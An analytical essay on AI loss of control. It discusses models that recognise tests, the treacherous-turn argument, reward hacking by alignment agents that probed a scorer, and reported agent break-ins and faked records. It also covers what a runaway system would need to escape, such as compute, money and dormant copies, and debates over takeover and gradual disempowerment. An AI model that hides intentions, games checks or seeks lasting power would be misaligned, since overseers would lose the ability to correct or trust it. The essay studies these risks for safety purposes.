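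Reward hacking can instead make scores too high, because a model that cheats can pass tasks it couldn't solve honestly, as many models did in Dreadnode's hacking challenges. METR rescores such runs, but marking a cheated task as failed can make the score too low, because the model might have solved it honestly if it had tried. Testers who correct the score and discard the transcript also lose useful information about the model's propensities.

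### Models that recognise a test

In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and warned that dangerous abilities could go undetected as a result. A model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or may deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability.

Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote during the staged sabotage scenario that it might be in a test. But a model that suspected a test just as often during ordinary work could not use that suspicion to behave well only when watched. Testers therefore need to compare how often the model suspects a test in each setting.

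Recognising a test doesn't always improve a model's behaviour. OpenAI's agents had recognised they were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. A model may also treat a situation as a harmless exercise when real people are at risk.

The best check so far has been to read what models write while they reason. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), AI review of GPT-5's reasoning in tests helped METR judge that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a list of questions gave METR further confidence that the results weren't misleading. Reading models' reasoning becomes less useful as they write down less of it.

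### Models that outsiders see late

The strongest models are often not available to the public. METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public, and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. A forecaster who relies on public scores may therefore be using outdated information.

Some outsiders get limited access before release. Anthropic gave METR ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible (METR, 2026). METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text.

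Test results can be out of date by the time they are published. METR (2026) recorded its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November. It judged the model substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and thought the model probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow by about a third in those 47 days. Testing before public release also does not prevent harm that starts inside the company, as the July attack did.

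### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes a case in which even excellent tests would fail. Suppose a system has a goal its developers would reject, and understands that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. While the system is weak, its best way to pursue the goal is to cooperate and wait. Once it is strong enough that nobody can stop it, it no longer has a reason to cooperate and pursues the goal openly. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn. Before the turn, developers might see accidents become rarer as their systems become smarter, and conclude that smarter systems are safer.

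Probability theory shows why a clean test record can't rule this out. Call a system trustworthy if it would behave well even with the power to do otherwise, and treacherous if it is only waiting. After a series of tests that the system passes,

new odds of treachery = old odds × *P*(pass all | treacherous) / *P*(pass all | trustworthy).

If trustworthy and treacherous systems both always pass, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests the developers run. Tests help only if a treacherous system sometimes fails them. Suppose the developers start with a 10% suspicion that a system is treacherous, and it passes 300 independent tests that a trustworthy system would always pass.

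| Chance that a treacherous system slips in each test | Suspicion after 300 passes |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% |
| 0.01% | 9.7% |
| 0 | 10% |

The developers don't know which row applies to them, and a more capable system would presumably slip less often. The tests may also not be independent, since a system that recognizes one scenario as a test will probably recognize 300 similar ones.

The argument can be refuted even though no amount of good behaviour counts against it, because people can test its premises separately. It requires the system to have an unwanted goal that extends beyond its current task, to reliably tell when people could still stop it, and to hide its intentions for as long as they could. The argument also doesn't treat good behaviour as a sign of treachery, which would make it impossible to refute.

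Most evidence suggests that today's models lack the full combination. The agents that METR studied in early 2026 were poor at stealth and, as far as METR knew, had not sought lasting power outside staged scenarios. Some models also cheat at hacking challenges and write down their plans, whereas a model patiently plotting against people would avoid attracting attention while they could still retrain it.

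Other evidence makes parts of the argument more plausible. Models increasingly recognise tests, and OpenAI's agents experimented with faking their records. Claude Sonnet 4.5's excellent score on the blackmail test did not carry over to unfamiliar situations, although nothing suggests that it was waiting for a chance to misbehave. The *AI 2027* scenario, as the AI Futures Project quotes it, raises the possibility that a model has learned to be honest only about things its evaluators can check.

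To rule out a treacherous turn, developers would need evidence that doesn't depend on how the system chooses to behave, such as a reliable way to read its goals from its internal activity. Without that, they might still catch treachery early, because a system would probably try to deceive its developers before it was good at it, and its first attempts would be clumsy enough to notice. This is the best reason to expect a warning. But developers who respond by training away each clumsy attempt may end up with a system that hides better, and if abilities improve quickly, the clumsy stage may last only a few months.

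## Why fast progress leaves less room to correct mistakes

A clumsy attempt at deception is a useful warning only if developers have time to work out what went wrong and fix it. Engineers make most technologies safe by trial and error. If a carmaker finds that its brakes fail in heavy rain, for example, it recalls the cars and changes the brakes on the next model, even though nobody foresaw the problem. Trial and error works only if people survive the failure and are still able to fix it, and if the fix arrives before the technology has changed too much for it to help.

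Science can take decades to correct an error. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the aether, an invisible medium that 19th-century physicists thought carried light. They gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. That mistake did little harm, but a mistaken belief that an AI system is safe could lead a company to deploy it, and the system might cause harm before anyone corrected the mistake.

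Even a quick response may not remove a fault. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) described some of the changes the company had made since. Anthropic blamed the incidents on poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It had already described both faults in its reports on earlier models.

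### What a year's delay costs

Suppose that a safeguard takes *T* months to design and install, and that the time horizon doubles every *d* months. By the time the safeguard is ready, the horizon has grown by a factor of

2^(*T*/*d*).

| Time to design and install | Growth if the horizon doubles every 7 months | Growth if it doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |
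| 6 months | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months | 3.3 times | 10 times |
| 18 months | 5.9 times | 32 times |

If a team started work in November 2026 on a safeguard for models with a 27-hour horizon and took a year, the horizon would grow to 89 hours in that time at the old rate of doubling every seven months. At the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues estimate, it would grow to about 272 hours, or nearly seven weeks of full-time human work. The team would have to finish in just over six months to face no more growth than a year brought at the old rate.

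These multiples depend only on the doubling time, not on the horizons, which are much less certain. If the doubling time is up to 10% shorter or longer than 3.6 months, the horizon grows by a factor of 8 to 13 in a year.

Some safety research takes months to become useful. According to Lindsey, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, now favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Existing safeguards can also weaken in the meantime. Lindsey notes that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor that relies on written reasoning may therefore need replacing just as its developers finish improving it.

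### Why a tenfold horizon is not tenfold danger

Danger does not grow in proportion to the time horizon, because a longer horizon raises the chance of success much more for some projects than for others. Suppose that METR's success curve, with the same steepness as in the earlier example (*b* = 0.7), also applied to harmful projects. If the horizon rose from 27 to 272 hours, a model's chance of completing a 1,000-hour project would rise about eightfold, from 2.5% to 21%, while its chance of completing a 10-hour project would rise only from 73% to 97%. These figures are probably too high for a project that people are trying to stop, since METR's software tasks mostly have no opponent.

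Danger also depends on the model's propensities and access, and some safeguards don't depend on the horizon. A computer that really has no network connection is as good a barrier to a model with a 272-hour horizon as to one with a 27-hour horizon. But a reviewer who can just about follow a 27-hour project may get lost in one ten times as long. Delay therefore matters most for safeguards that require people to understand the work.

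### One attempt or many

Some failures destroy the means of fixing them. In 1982, engineers sent a software update to the Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive updates, and the engineers never regained contact. Eliezer Yudkowsky tells this story in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* to explain why he thinks people will get only one attempt at superintelligence.

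Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also make this argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's online resources, which *A non review of if anyone builds it everyone dies* quotes, distinguish the time before AI is powerful enough to kill people from the time after. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers can safely experiment only on systems that are too weak to take control.
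2. Systems strong enough to take control will differ from these in many ways, and one difference is that they can work out that they would succeed.
3. So researchers must rely on methods that they have never tried under the conditions that matter most.
4. If the methods fail under those conditions, people lose the ability to correct them.

Yudkowsky compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion. His comparison is about a treacherous turn, but the argument also applies to honest mistakes. NASA knew the relevant physics and had experience with earlier probes, yet it lost the Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. Tests on Earth could not fully reproduce eleven months of leakage in zero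 gravity.

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that people have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he denies that this prevents them from learning through earlier failures. Developers train systems continuously as they become more capable, so he sees no need for one drastic leap from weak to strong. He expects a system able to overpower people to have predecessors that could do slightly less impressive things, and training would work against any that hid their abilities. Researchers can also study deception in weaker systems before it becomes dangerous. Christiano worries more about institutions, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment and may not be forced to solve it until it is too late.

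Yudkowsky replies that he never claimed there was nothing to learn from weaker systems. France, for example, learned from the First World War and built the Maginot Line, but Germany then invaded through the Ardennes forest, where the defences were thin. A commenter on his post points out that the real disagreement is about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones. Examples from spacecraft and fortifications can show that lessons sometimes fail to carry over, but not how often this will happen with AI.

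The room to correct mistakes depends largely on how much AI improves at each step. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts that AI will pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, and cites AlphaGo Zero, which went from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player in three days. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could learn by playing against itself. Few other kinds of work are like that. Lawfare's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves open.

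*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that the first AI systems to take over alignment work may need to align only a slightly more capable successor, much as people do now. Small steps help less than one might expect if errors build up. If each of 20 steps has a 2% chance of a fatal error, the chance of getting through them all is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%.

Forty steps of half the size, each with a 1% chance of failure, also give a 67% chance that none fails. Gradual progress improves the odds only if halving a step more than halves its risk, or if people use the time between steps to find and repair errors. Fast progress takes away that time even when every step is small.

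Christiano's view would gain support if repairs kept working several generations later and each serious failure had first appeared in a milder form. Yudkowsky and Soares's view would gain support if repairs regularly failed in the next generation or serious failures came without milder ones first. The evidence on warnings so far favours Christiano, since OpenAI's staff saw agents using a message board weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. The staff let the tests continue, which also supports his worry about institutions. The evidence on repairs is less consistent. The training that stopped Claude Sonnet 4.5 from blackmailing people did not carry over well to unfamiliar situations, but other methods worked on somewhat larger models. This evidence cannot settle what would happen with a system able to take control, because nobody has yet observed one.

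### AI as a safety researcher

Christiano also argues that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should be able to greatly speed up alignment research. Anthropic tested a small part of this idea in an experiment it published in April 2026.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a weak model as the teacher of a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The models had to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. The measure of success was

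gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the method has recovered three quarters of the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days adjusting four published methods and recovered 23%. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then proposed their own ideas, ran experiments and shared the results. They recovered 97% within five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The comparison is uneven because the agents worked for 800 hours in total, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112.

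In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), people chose the problem and the scoring. The paper explains that the problem was unusually well suited to automation, with a single objective score, and that most alignment problems are less neat. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics but 47% on programming, and their second-best method made programming results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They suspect that they adapted the method poorly, and they tried only one.

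The agents also cheated. They could submit answers to the scorer as often as they liked, so some changed one answer at a time and watched the score to learn which answers were correct. Nobody on the team had predicted these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the results where it caught cheating. People could check this work fairly easily, but they may not be able to check more advanced research.

A follow-up in August came closer to what developers would need. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes how Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score. Anthropic's own training closed 72% of the gap in the released version of Opus 4.8. This is good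 evidence that a weaker model can help align a somewhat stronger one, but Anthropic did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further reinforcement learning.

The strongest reason for doubt is that researchers have no safe way to check the answers to some alignment questions. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a researcher at the UK's AI Security Institute, contrasts this with capabilities research, where a company can try an idea and see whether the model's scores go up. Testing directly whether a superintelligence is aligned would mean releasing it, which could be catastrophic if it isn't. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, and AI trained to please human reviewers may make the kind of mistakes that reviewers miss.

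Bowkis and colleagues, from the same institute, add that a large body of AI-written evidence may be weaker than it looks. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion. But if copies of one AI write the studies, they may all rely on the same assumption. If that assumption has a 5% chance of being false, and all ten studies would clear the dangerous model if it were, the chance of a unanimous mistake is about 5%. Another hundred studies of the same kind would not reduce it.

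*Can we safely automate alignment research* is more hopeful about the experimental part of the field, because it resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of judging. That seems right for failures researchers can already measure. That record is less helpful for deciding whether success on today's tests is evidence of how a much more capable system would behave.

AI may also speed up the problem as much as the solution. A safeguard might need eight months of research and four months of testing and installation, while the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. If AI doubled the pace of everything, the safeguard would take six months and the horizon would double every 1.8 months, so the horizon would still grow tenfold before the safeguard was ready. If testing and installation still took four months while everything else sped up, the horizon would grow about 22-fold. Research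 would then have to become four times as fast to limit the growth to tenfold.

### How autonomy and speed combine

Autonomy increases the harm an undetected fault can do, and fast progress leaves people less time to find it. If a company replaces its models every three months but needs four months to find and fix a fault, the next model is already in use when the repair is ready. That model may have inherited the fault or need a different repair.

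The number of serious faults at work at any moment is, on average,

new faults per month × months needed to find and fix each one.

Suppose AI progress introduces six serious faults a year and each takes four months to fix, so an average of two are active at any time. If progress becomes three times as fast and introduces 18 faults a year, but each still takes four months to fix, an average of six are active. If agents also take ten times as many actions without a check, each active fault does about ten times as much harm, and the total harm is about 30 times as great. Greater autonomy may also introduce new faults. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than individual agents.

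The calculation assumes that faster progress brings proportionally more faults and that people take as long as before to fix them. Either assumption could be wrong. Agents that do more work also reveal their faults sooner. If better monitoring cut the repair time from four months to one, only 1.5 faults would be active on average, fewer than at the start.

The two factors also don't amplify each other when one of them is close to zero. If an agent runs a warehouse alone for five years on a model that nobody changes, each fault could do a lot of damage, but people would find the faults one by one and few new ones would appear. In the opposite case, a very capable system only answers questions, and its successor is far more capable a few months later, but a person still decides what to do with each answer. The system could still mislead people or help someone with bad intentions. If users start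 running the programs it writes without reading them, it has also gained some autonomy.

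## What would turn a lapse into a permanent loss of control

OpenAI lost control of about 1,200 agents in July 2026 and regained it by the end of the month. A loss of control is permanent only if the system keeps operating while people who know about it try to stop it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sorts scenarios by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Governments need an emergency plan for the costly scenarios. No emergency plan will help if regaining control is impossible, so people have to act beforehand to make it possible, even if it would still be costly.

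### What a runaway system would need

To stay out of human control permanently, a system would need computing power, money, ways to survive a partial shutdown, people or machines to act for it in the physical world, and the ability to withstand a government determined to eliminate it.

The need for computing power is currently the clearest limit. A traditional botnet, a network of hijacked devices controlled from one place, costs little to run because its software is small. AI agents need a large model and specialised chips. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, quotes Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, who calls this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". Companies that sell access to a model can monitor customers and cut them off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, remove that check, but somebody still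 has to pay for the chips. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's own computers, so the company could stop them by ending its tests. They would have been much harder to stop if they had copied their model to a data centre whose owner didn't notice.

The bill for the chips would be large. Anthropic's nine alignment agents cost about $18,000 for 800 hours of work, or $22.50 an hour. At that rate, 1,200 agents working day and night would cost

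1,200 × $22.50 × 24 = $648,000 a day,

or about $237 million a year. A system could try to earn or steal this. Sabin reports that hackers already use AI agents to extort companies, which suggests that agents can do part of the work, but in those cases people are in charge. A system on its own would also have to keep its money where banks and cloud companies could not freeze it. Falling prices for computing would make all of this easier.

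The evidence on survival is more worrying. OpenAI's agents replaced their message board within about a day after the tests restarted, and later agents used material earlier ones had left to regain access. OpenAI also overlooked one version of the model for several days. But the agents came back because OpenAI itself kept launching new ones. METR had judged a few months earlier that rogue deployments inside AI companies could not yet be made to last. Gruetzemacher expects a more capable system to hide dormant copies on many devices and restart when people relax emergency measures, so containing it would not be enough.

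Even a system that survived on stolen chips would depend on people to repair power lines, replace failed chips and run the factories that make new ones. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to function worldwide: data centres, networks, power, production and robots. Robots cannot yet do all this work, so for now a system would have to persuade, pay, deceive or threaten people into doing it. Bengio and colleagues report that, in experiments, AI-generated content can influence people as effectively as human-written content. Getting someone to maintain a power station for years is a different task from influencing them in an experiment, although it may take only a salary and an employer who seems legitimate.

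No AI system has yet faced a determined response from a government. Gruetzemacher proposes measures that escalate from isolating some computers to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, the power supply. Cutting the power could itself kill many people, since hospitals, food and water depend on electricity. A loss of control might therefore become permanent without the system defeating anyone, if switching it off did more harm than people were willing to accept or if they argued about it for too long. Gruetzemacher's main proposal is to reduce that harm in advance, for example with food reserves and backup power, and to let people control energy infrastructure with physical switches that no software can override.

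These needs also give people several places to intervene, because a system that has chips and money but nobody to repair its data centres will eventually fail. But they are requirements for lasting control, and a catastrophe can be permanent without it. If a system helped to release a pathogen that killed everyone, the failure of its data centres a year later would not undo the harm.

### A decisive strategic advantage

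In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how one actor might meet all these requirements at once by gaining a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A state, company or AI system with that lead could overcome any response. Bostrom thought that a fast enough rise from human level to superintelligence would probably give the first project such a lead, because its rivals would have no time to catch up.

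The effect of speed is easy to calculate. If two projects follow the same path, one *L* months behind the other, and capability doubles every *d* months, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*).

METR's time horizon currently doubles every 3.6 months, so a developer with a six-month lead would have a model with a time horizon about 3.2 times that of its rivals' models. If the doubling time fell to two weeks, the same lead would allow 13 doublings, a factor of about 8,000. An intelligence explosion could therefore turn an ordinary commercial lead into an enormous one. But the time horizon doesn't measure power, and nobody knows what multiple of it would be decisive. Rivals might also steal the leader's model or copy its methods, which would shorten the lead.

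MIRI argues that a superintelligence would surpass people by a wide margin. Transistors can switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. The width of the human birth canal limited how large brains could evolve, but developers can sometimes give an AI system ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. People can also redesign software much faster than evolution redesigns a brain. MIRI concludes that AI is unlikely to stay at the level of the best human scientists for long. It expects AI to become superior to people in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones, and thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would probably cause human extinction.

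MIRI has good reasons to expect AI to pass human level, and recent results in programming and mathematics fit them. Its argument is weaker where it relies on the word "military". If a superintelligence is by definition better than humanity at war, it follows almost automatically that people could not defeat it. But if the definition covers only cognitive work, the system would make better plans than any general and might still have no army. The argument must then also explain how superior thinking would lead to control of chips, factories and weapons.

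### The case that AI is a normal technology

Two computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, dispute that step in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they argue that control depends on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but tools and knowledge have given them the power to alter the planet's climate. An AI system likewise becomes powerful only if it obtains the means to act, which people can withhold.

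Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two steps, from greater capability to greater power and from greater power to a loss of control. Bostrom and MIRI doubt that people can prevent the first step, so they want to make sure that a very powerful system would have the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think that aligning models is unreliable and that people should instead keep capable systems from gaining power. They recommend methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as giving each program only the access it needs, making actions reversible and installing circuit breakers, which stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety limit.

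Narayanan and Kapoor also expect practical limits to slow AI's development and adoption. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better than any human at chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads can kill people. They expect similarly slow progress in other work where errors can do serious harm. If they are right, no sudden improvement in a model could give it control of the economy, because companies would still be testing it and reorganising themselves around it.

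They also argue that AI should be compared with people who have AI tools, rather than with people alone. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They point out that in some tests of AI persuasion the subjects had nothing to lose, and that others asked them at most to give up a £20 bonus to charity. This is a fair criticism of the tests, but it does less to show that persuasion is harmless, because an AI system could make helping it seem to be in a person's interest, most simply by paying them.

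Defenders would also have AI. Google, for example, uses language models to find security flaws in open-source software before attackers do. The journalist Franzen (2026) argues in an opinion piece, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, that humanity could fight a hostile AI with comparably powerful AIs on its side. This assumes that the defending systems would not share the attacker's flaws and join it. Nearly all the OpenAI agents that saw the attack on Hugging Face being organised joined in. Franzen also believes that any AI able to destroy humanity would be intelligent enough to value it, but intelligence alone gives little reason to expect a system to have that goal.

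Narayanan and Kapoor leave out military AI because it involves classified capabilities and needs a separate analysis. This omission matters a lot for whether a loss of control would be permanent, since control of weapons could decide whether a system withstands a government's response. They also describe what they consider the median outcome, and decline to predict what comes after the advanced AI they have in mind. Their essay therefore argues that a superintelligence with overwhelming power is unlikely to appear in the foreseeable future, but offers much less help if one does.

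### How both cases fared in 2026

Events in the summer of 2026 tested both views on systems well below superintelligence. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a swarm as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

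The security specialists Sabin interviewed disagreed about this. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because they would need to break into only a few widely used software suppliers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered taking over the whole internet nearly impossible because the internet consists of many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions omit the steps between concept and result. Madduluri's claim is much easier to defend than Amodei's. A swarm could do great damage through a few suppliers and still lose its access within weeks, in which case the loss of control would be bounded rather than permanent.

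Kapoor and Narayanan revised part of their position in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026). They wrote that they had paid too little attention to the risks of developing and testing AI, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. The first admission matters most, because slow adoption doesn't prevent harm that happens before deployment, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test. The agents also obtained much of their access themselves, which shows that capability can turn into power without anyone's consent. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar case in early August, soon after Anthropic disclosed one.

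Kapoor and Narayanan also have good grounds for keeping their main claim. They argue that known control methods would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and that the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces. The public reacted fiercely even though the damage was small. Kapoor and Narayanan would expect this if dangerous abilities develop gradually and give people time to respond. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep pace with capability, provided that companies and governments invest in it.

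Hugging Face's defence is some evidence that AI helps both attackers and defenders, although the safety filters on commercial models hindered only the defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan now think it plausible that better agents will shift the balance in hacking towards attackers, and they want urgent action in case that happens.

Nothing in 2026 came close to giving an AI system a decisive strategic advantage. No system is known to have secured its own chips and income, and people ended each of these incidents without extraordinary measures. Judging by the year's events, the normal-technology view better describes how much power AI systems have, while Amodei's view better describes how carelessly companies can let them acquire it. Neither side can infer from these events how a much more capable system would fare.

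*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) expresses the remaining disagreement as a gap,

*G* = *C*_AI − *C*_control,

where *C*_AI stands for the capabilities of AI that could have serious consequences, and *C*_control for society's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt it. If the first grows faster than the second, the gap widens, but that alone does not establish that control is inadequate. Control may have started far ahead. Since neither quantity has a unit, the formula cannot tell anyone how far ahead it is. Amodei thinks the margin could be gone within a year, and Kapoor and Narayanan think investment can preserve it.

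### Losing control without a takeover

People could also give up control piece by piece, with no AI system ever seizing it. Jan Kulveit and co-authors named this gradual disempowerment in a 2025 paper. They describe an outcome in which, in a phrase that Chin and colleagues quote, humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
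2. As AI does more of this work better or more cheaply, institutions need people less.
3. People keep their votes and legal rights for a time, but the institutions that enforce these have less reason to respect them.
4. When people want the work and the decisions back, they no longer have the skills, money or influence to take them.

People could come to depend on an AI system through a series of sensible steps, even if no AI system has a hidden goal. Suppose a tax office lets an AI system draft its decisions while officials check them. The drafts are good, so the office stops replacing officials who retire. Ten years later, the AI also proposes changes to the tax rules, and nobody at the office can process a return by hand. The government could still switch the system off, but it would then have no revenue to pay pensions.

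*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also describes the philosopher Adam Bales's distinction between three ways AI could disempower people. It could dominate them by exercising power over them, incapacitate them by undermining their ability to get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A takeover would involve domination. The tax office case is closer to disenfranchisement, which people might not notice while the system still gives them most of what they want. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, accordingly treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks.

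Slow adoption does not protect against a gradual loss of control, though it is the best argument against a sudden takeover. A transfer of control that takes 40 years can be as complete as one that takes four, although people would have longer to notice it and object. Adoption has also been fast in one sense. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such figures that occasionally using a chatbot is very different from reorganising work around it.

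They expect people to move into specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running machines. They argue that poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. That is a reason to expect somebody to stay in control of most systems, but a weaker reason to expect most people to have a say, because a company may control its AI very well and still not need anyone else.

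Emergency measures are also of limited use on this path. Gruetzemacher classes gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control and recommends circuit breakers for accidents. A circuit breaker can stop trading programs that are driving each other into a crash, and the market can reopen an hour later. But if a society can no longer feed itself without AI, tripping the breaker causes the disaster it was supposed to prevent. Keeping enough trained people to run essential services by hand would help more, although it costs money every year and seems wasteful until there is an emergency.

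In November 2026, the leaders of the AI companies disagreed over which decisions to hand over to AI. Axios reported on 25 November that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases ought to. It also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about entrusting life-critical decisions to AI. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, and OpenAI's Sam Altman argued publicly for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic. Anthropic responded that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Axios stood by its report.

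Amodei distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. The distinction is clear at the extremes, and few people would say that a passenger in a self-driving car has given up self-government. Gradual disempowerment is a problem because the cases in between are unclear. Assessing one tax return or drafting one regulation is a task, but a system that assesses all of a state's tax returns and drafts all its regulations does much of the governing. Keeping humans in charge is just as vague if it only means that a minister signs what the system has written.

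### How likely people think a catastrophe is

Estimates of the danger range from a fraction of one percent to near certainty. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents, asked specifically about such an outcome resulting from an inability to control AI, gave a median of 10%. One cause cannot be more likely than all causes together, so the difference shows that these estimates are rough.

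Individual researchers have given higher figures. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports one from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, and MIRI quotes two from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median, 2022) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 0.38% |
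| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | Extinction caused by AI | By 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers (median, 2023) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No limit | 5% |
| Hinton, in an interview | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| Hinton, April 2024 | "Existential threat" | No limit | More than 50% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |

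Franzen cites a September 2026 poll of roughly 2,300 people in which 64% thought it at least somewhat likely that advanced AI would one day threaten human survival. A think tank had criticised an earlier AI survey by the same firm for leading questions, and threatening human survival could mean much less than ending it.

The estimates differ partly because people were answering different questions. Extinction is narrower than permanent disempowerment, and ten years is much shorter than the rest of the century. But adjusting for the period makes the disagreement larger. Spread evenly over time, Hubinger's 10% in ten years is about 1% a year, while the superforecasters' 0.38% over 78 years is about 0.005% a year, roughly a 200-fold difference. Few people think the risk is constant, but no plausible way of spreading it over time would close that gap.

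Small disagreements between forecasters also multiply, because a permanent loss of control requires several things to happen. A forecaster who is somewhat more pessimistic about each ends up far more pessimistic about all of them happening. The figures below are invented, and each applies only if the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| Someone builds superintelligence this century | 50% | 90% |
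| It tends to resist control | 20% | 80% |
| It gets past the safeguards | 20% | 70% |
| People cannot regain control | 20% | 80% |
| All four | 0.4% | 40% |

The two never differ by more than a factor of four on any one step, yet their conclusions differ by a factor of 100. Splitting the problem into steps can also mislead, because people tend to forget that the steps are correlated. A system capable enough to get past good safeguards is probably also harder to bring back under control.

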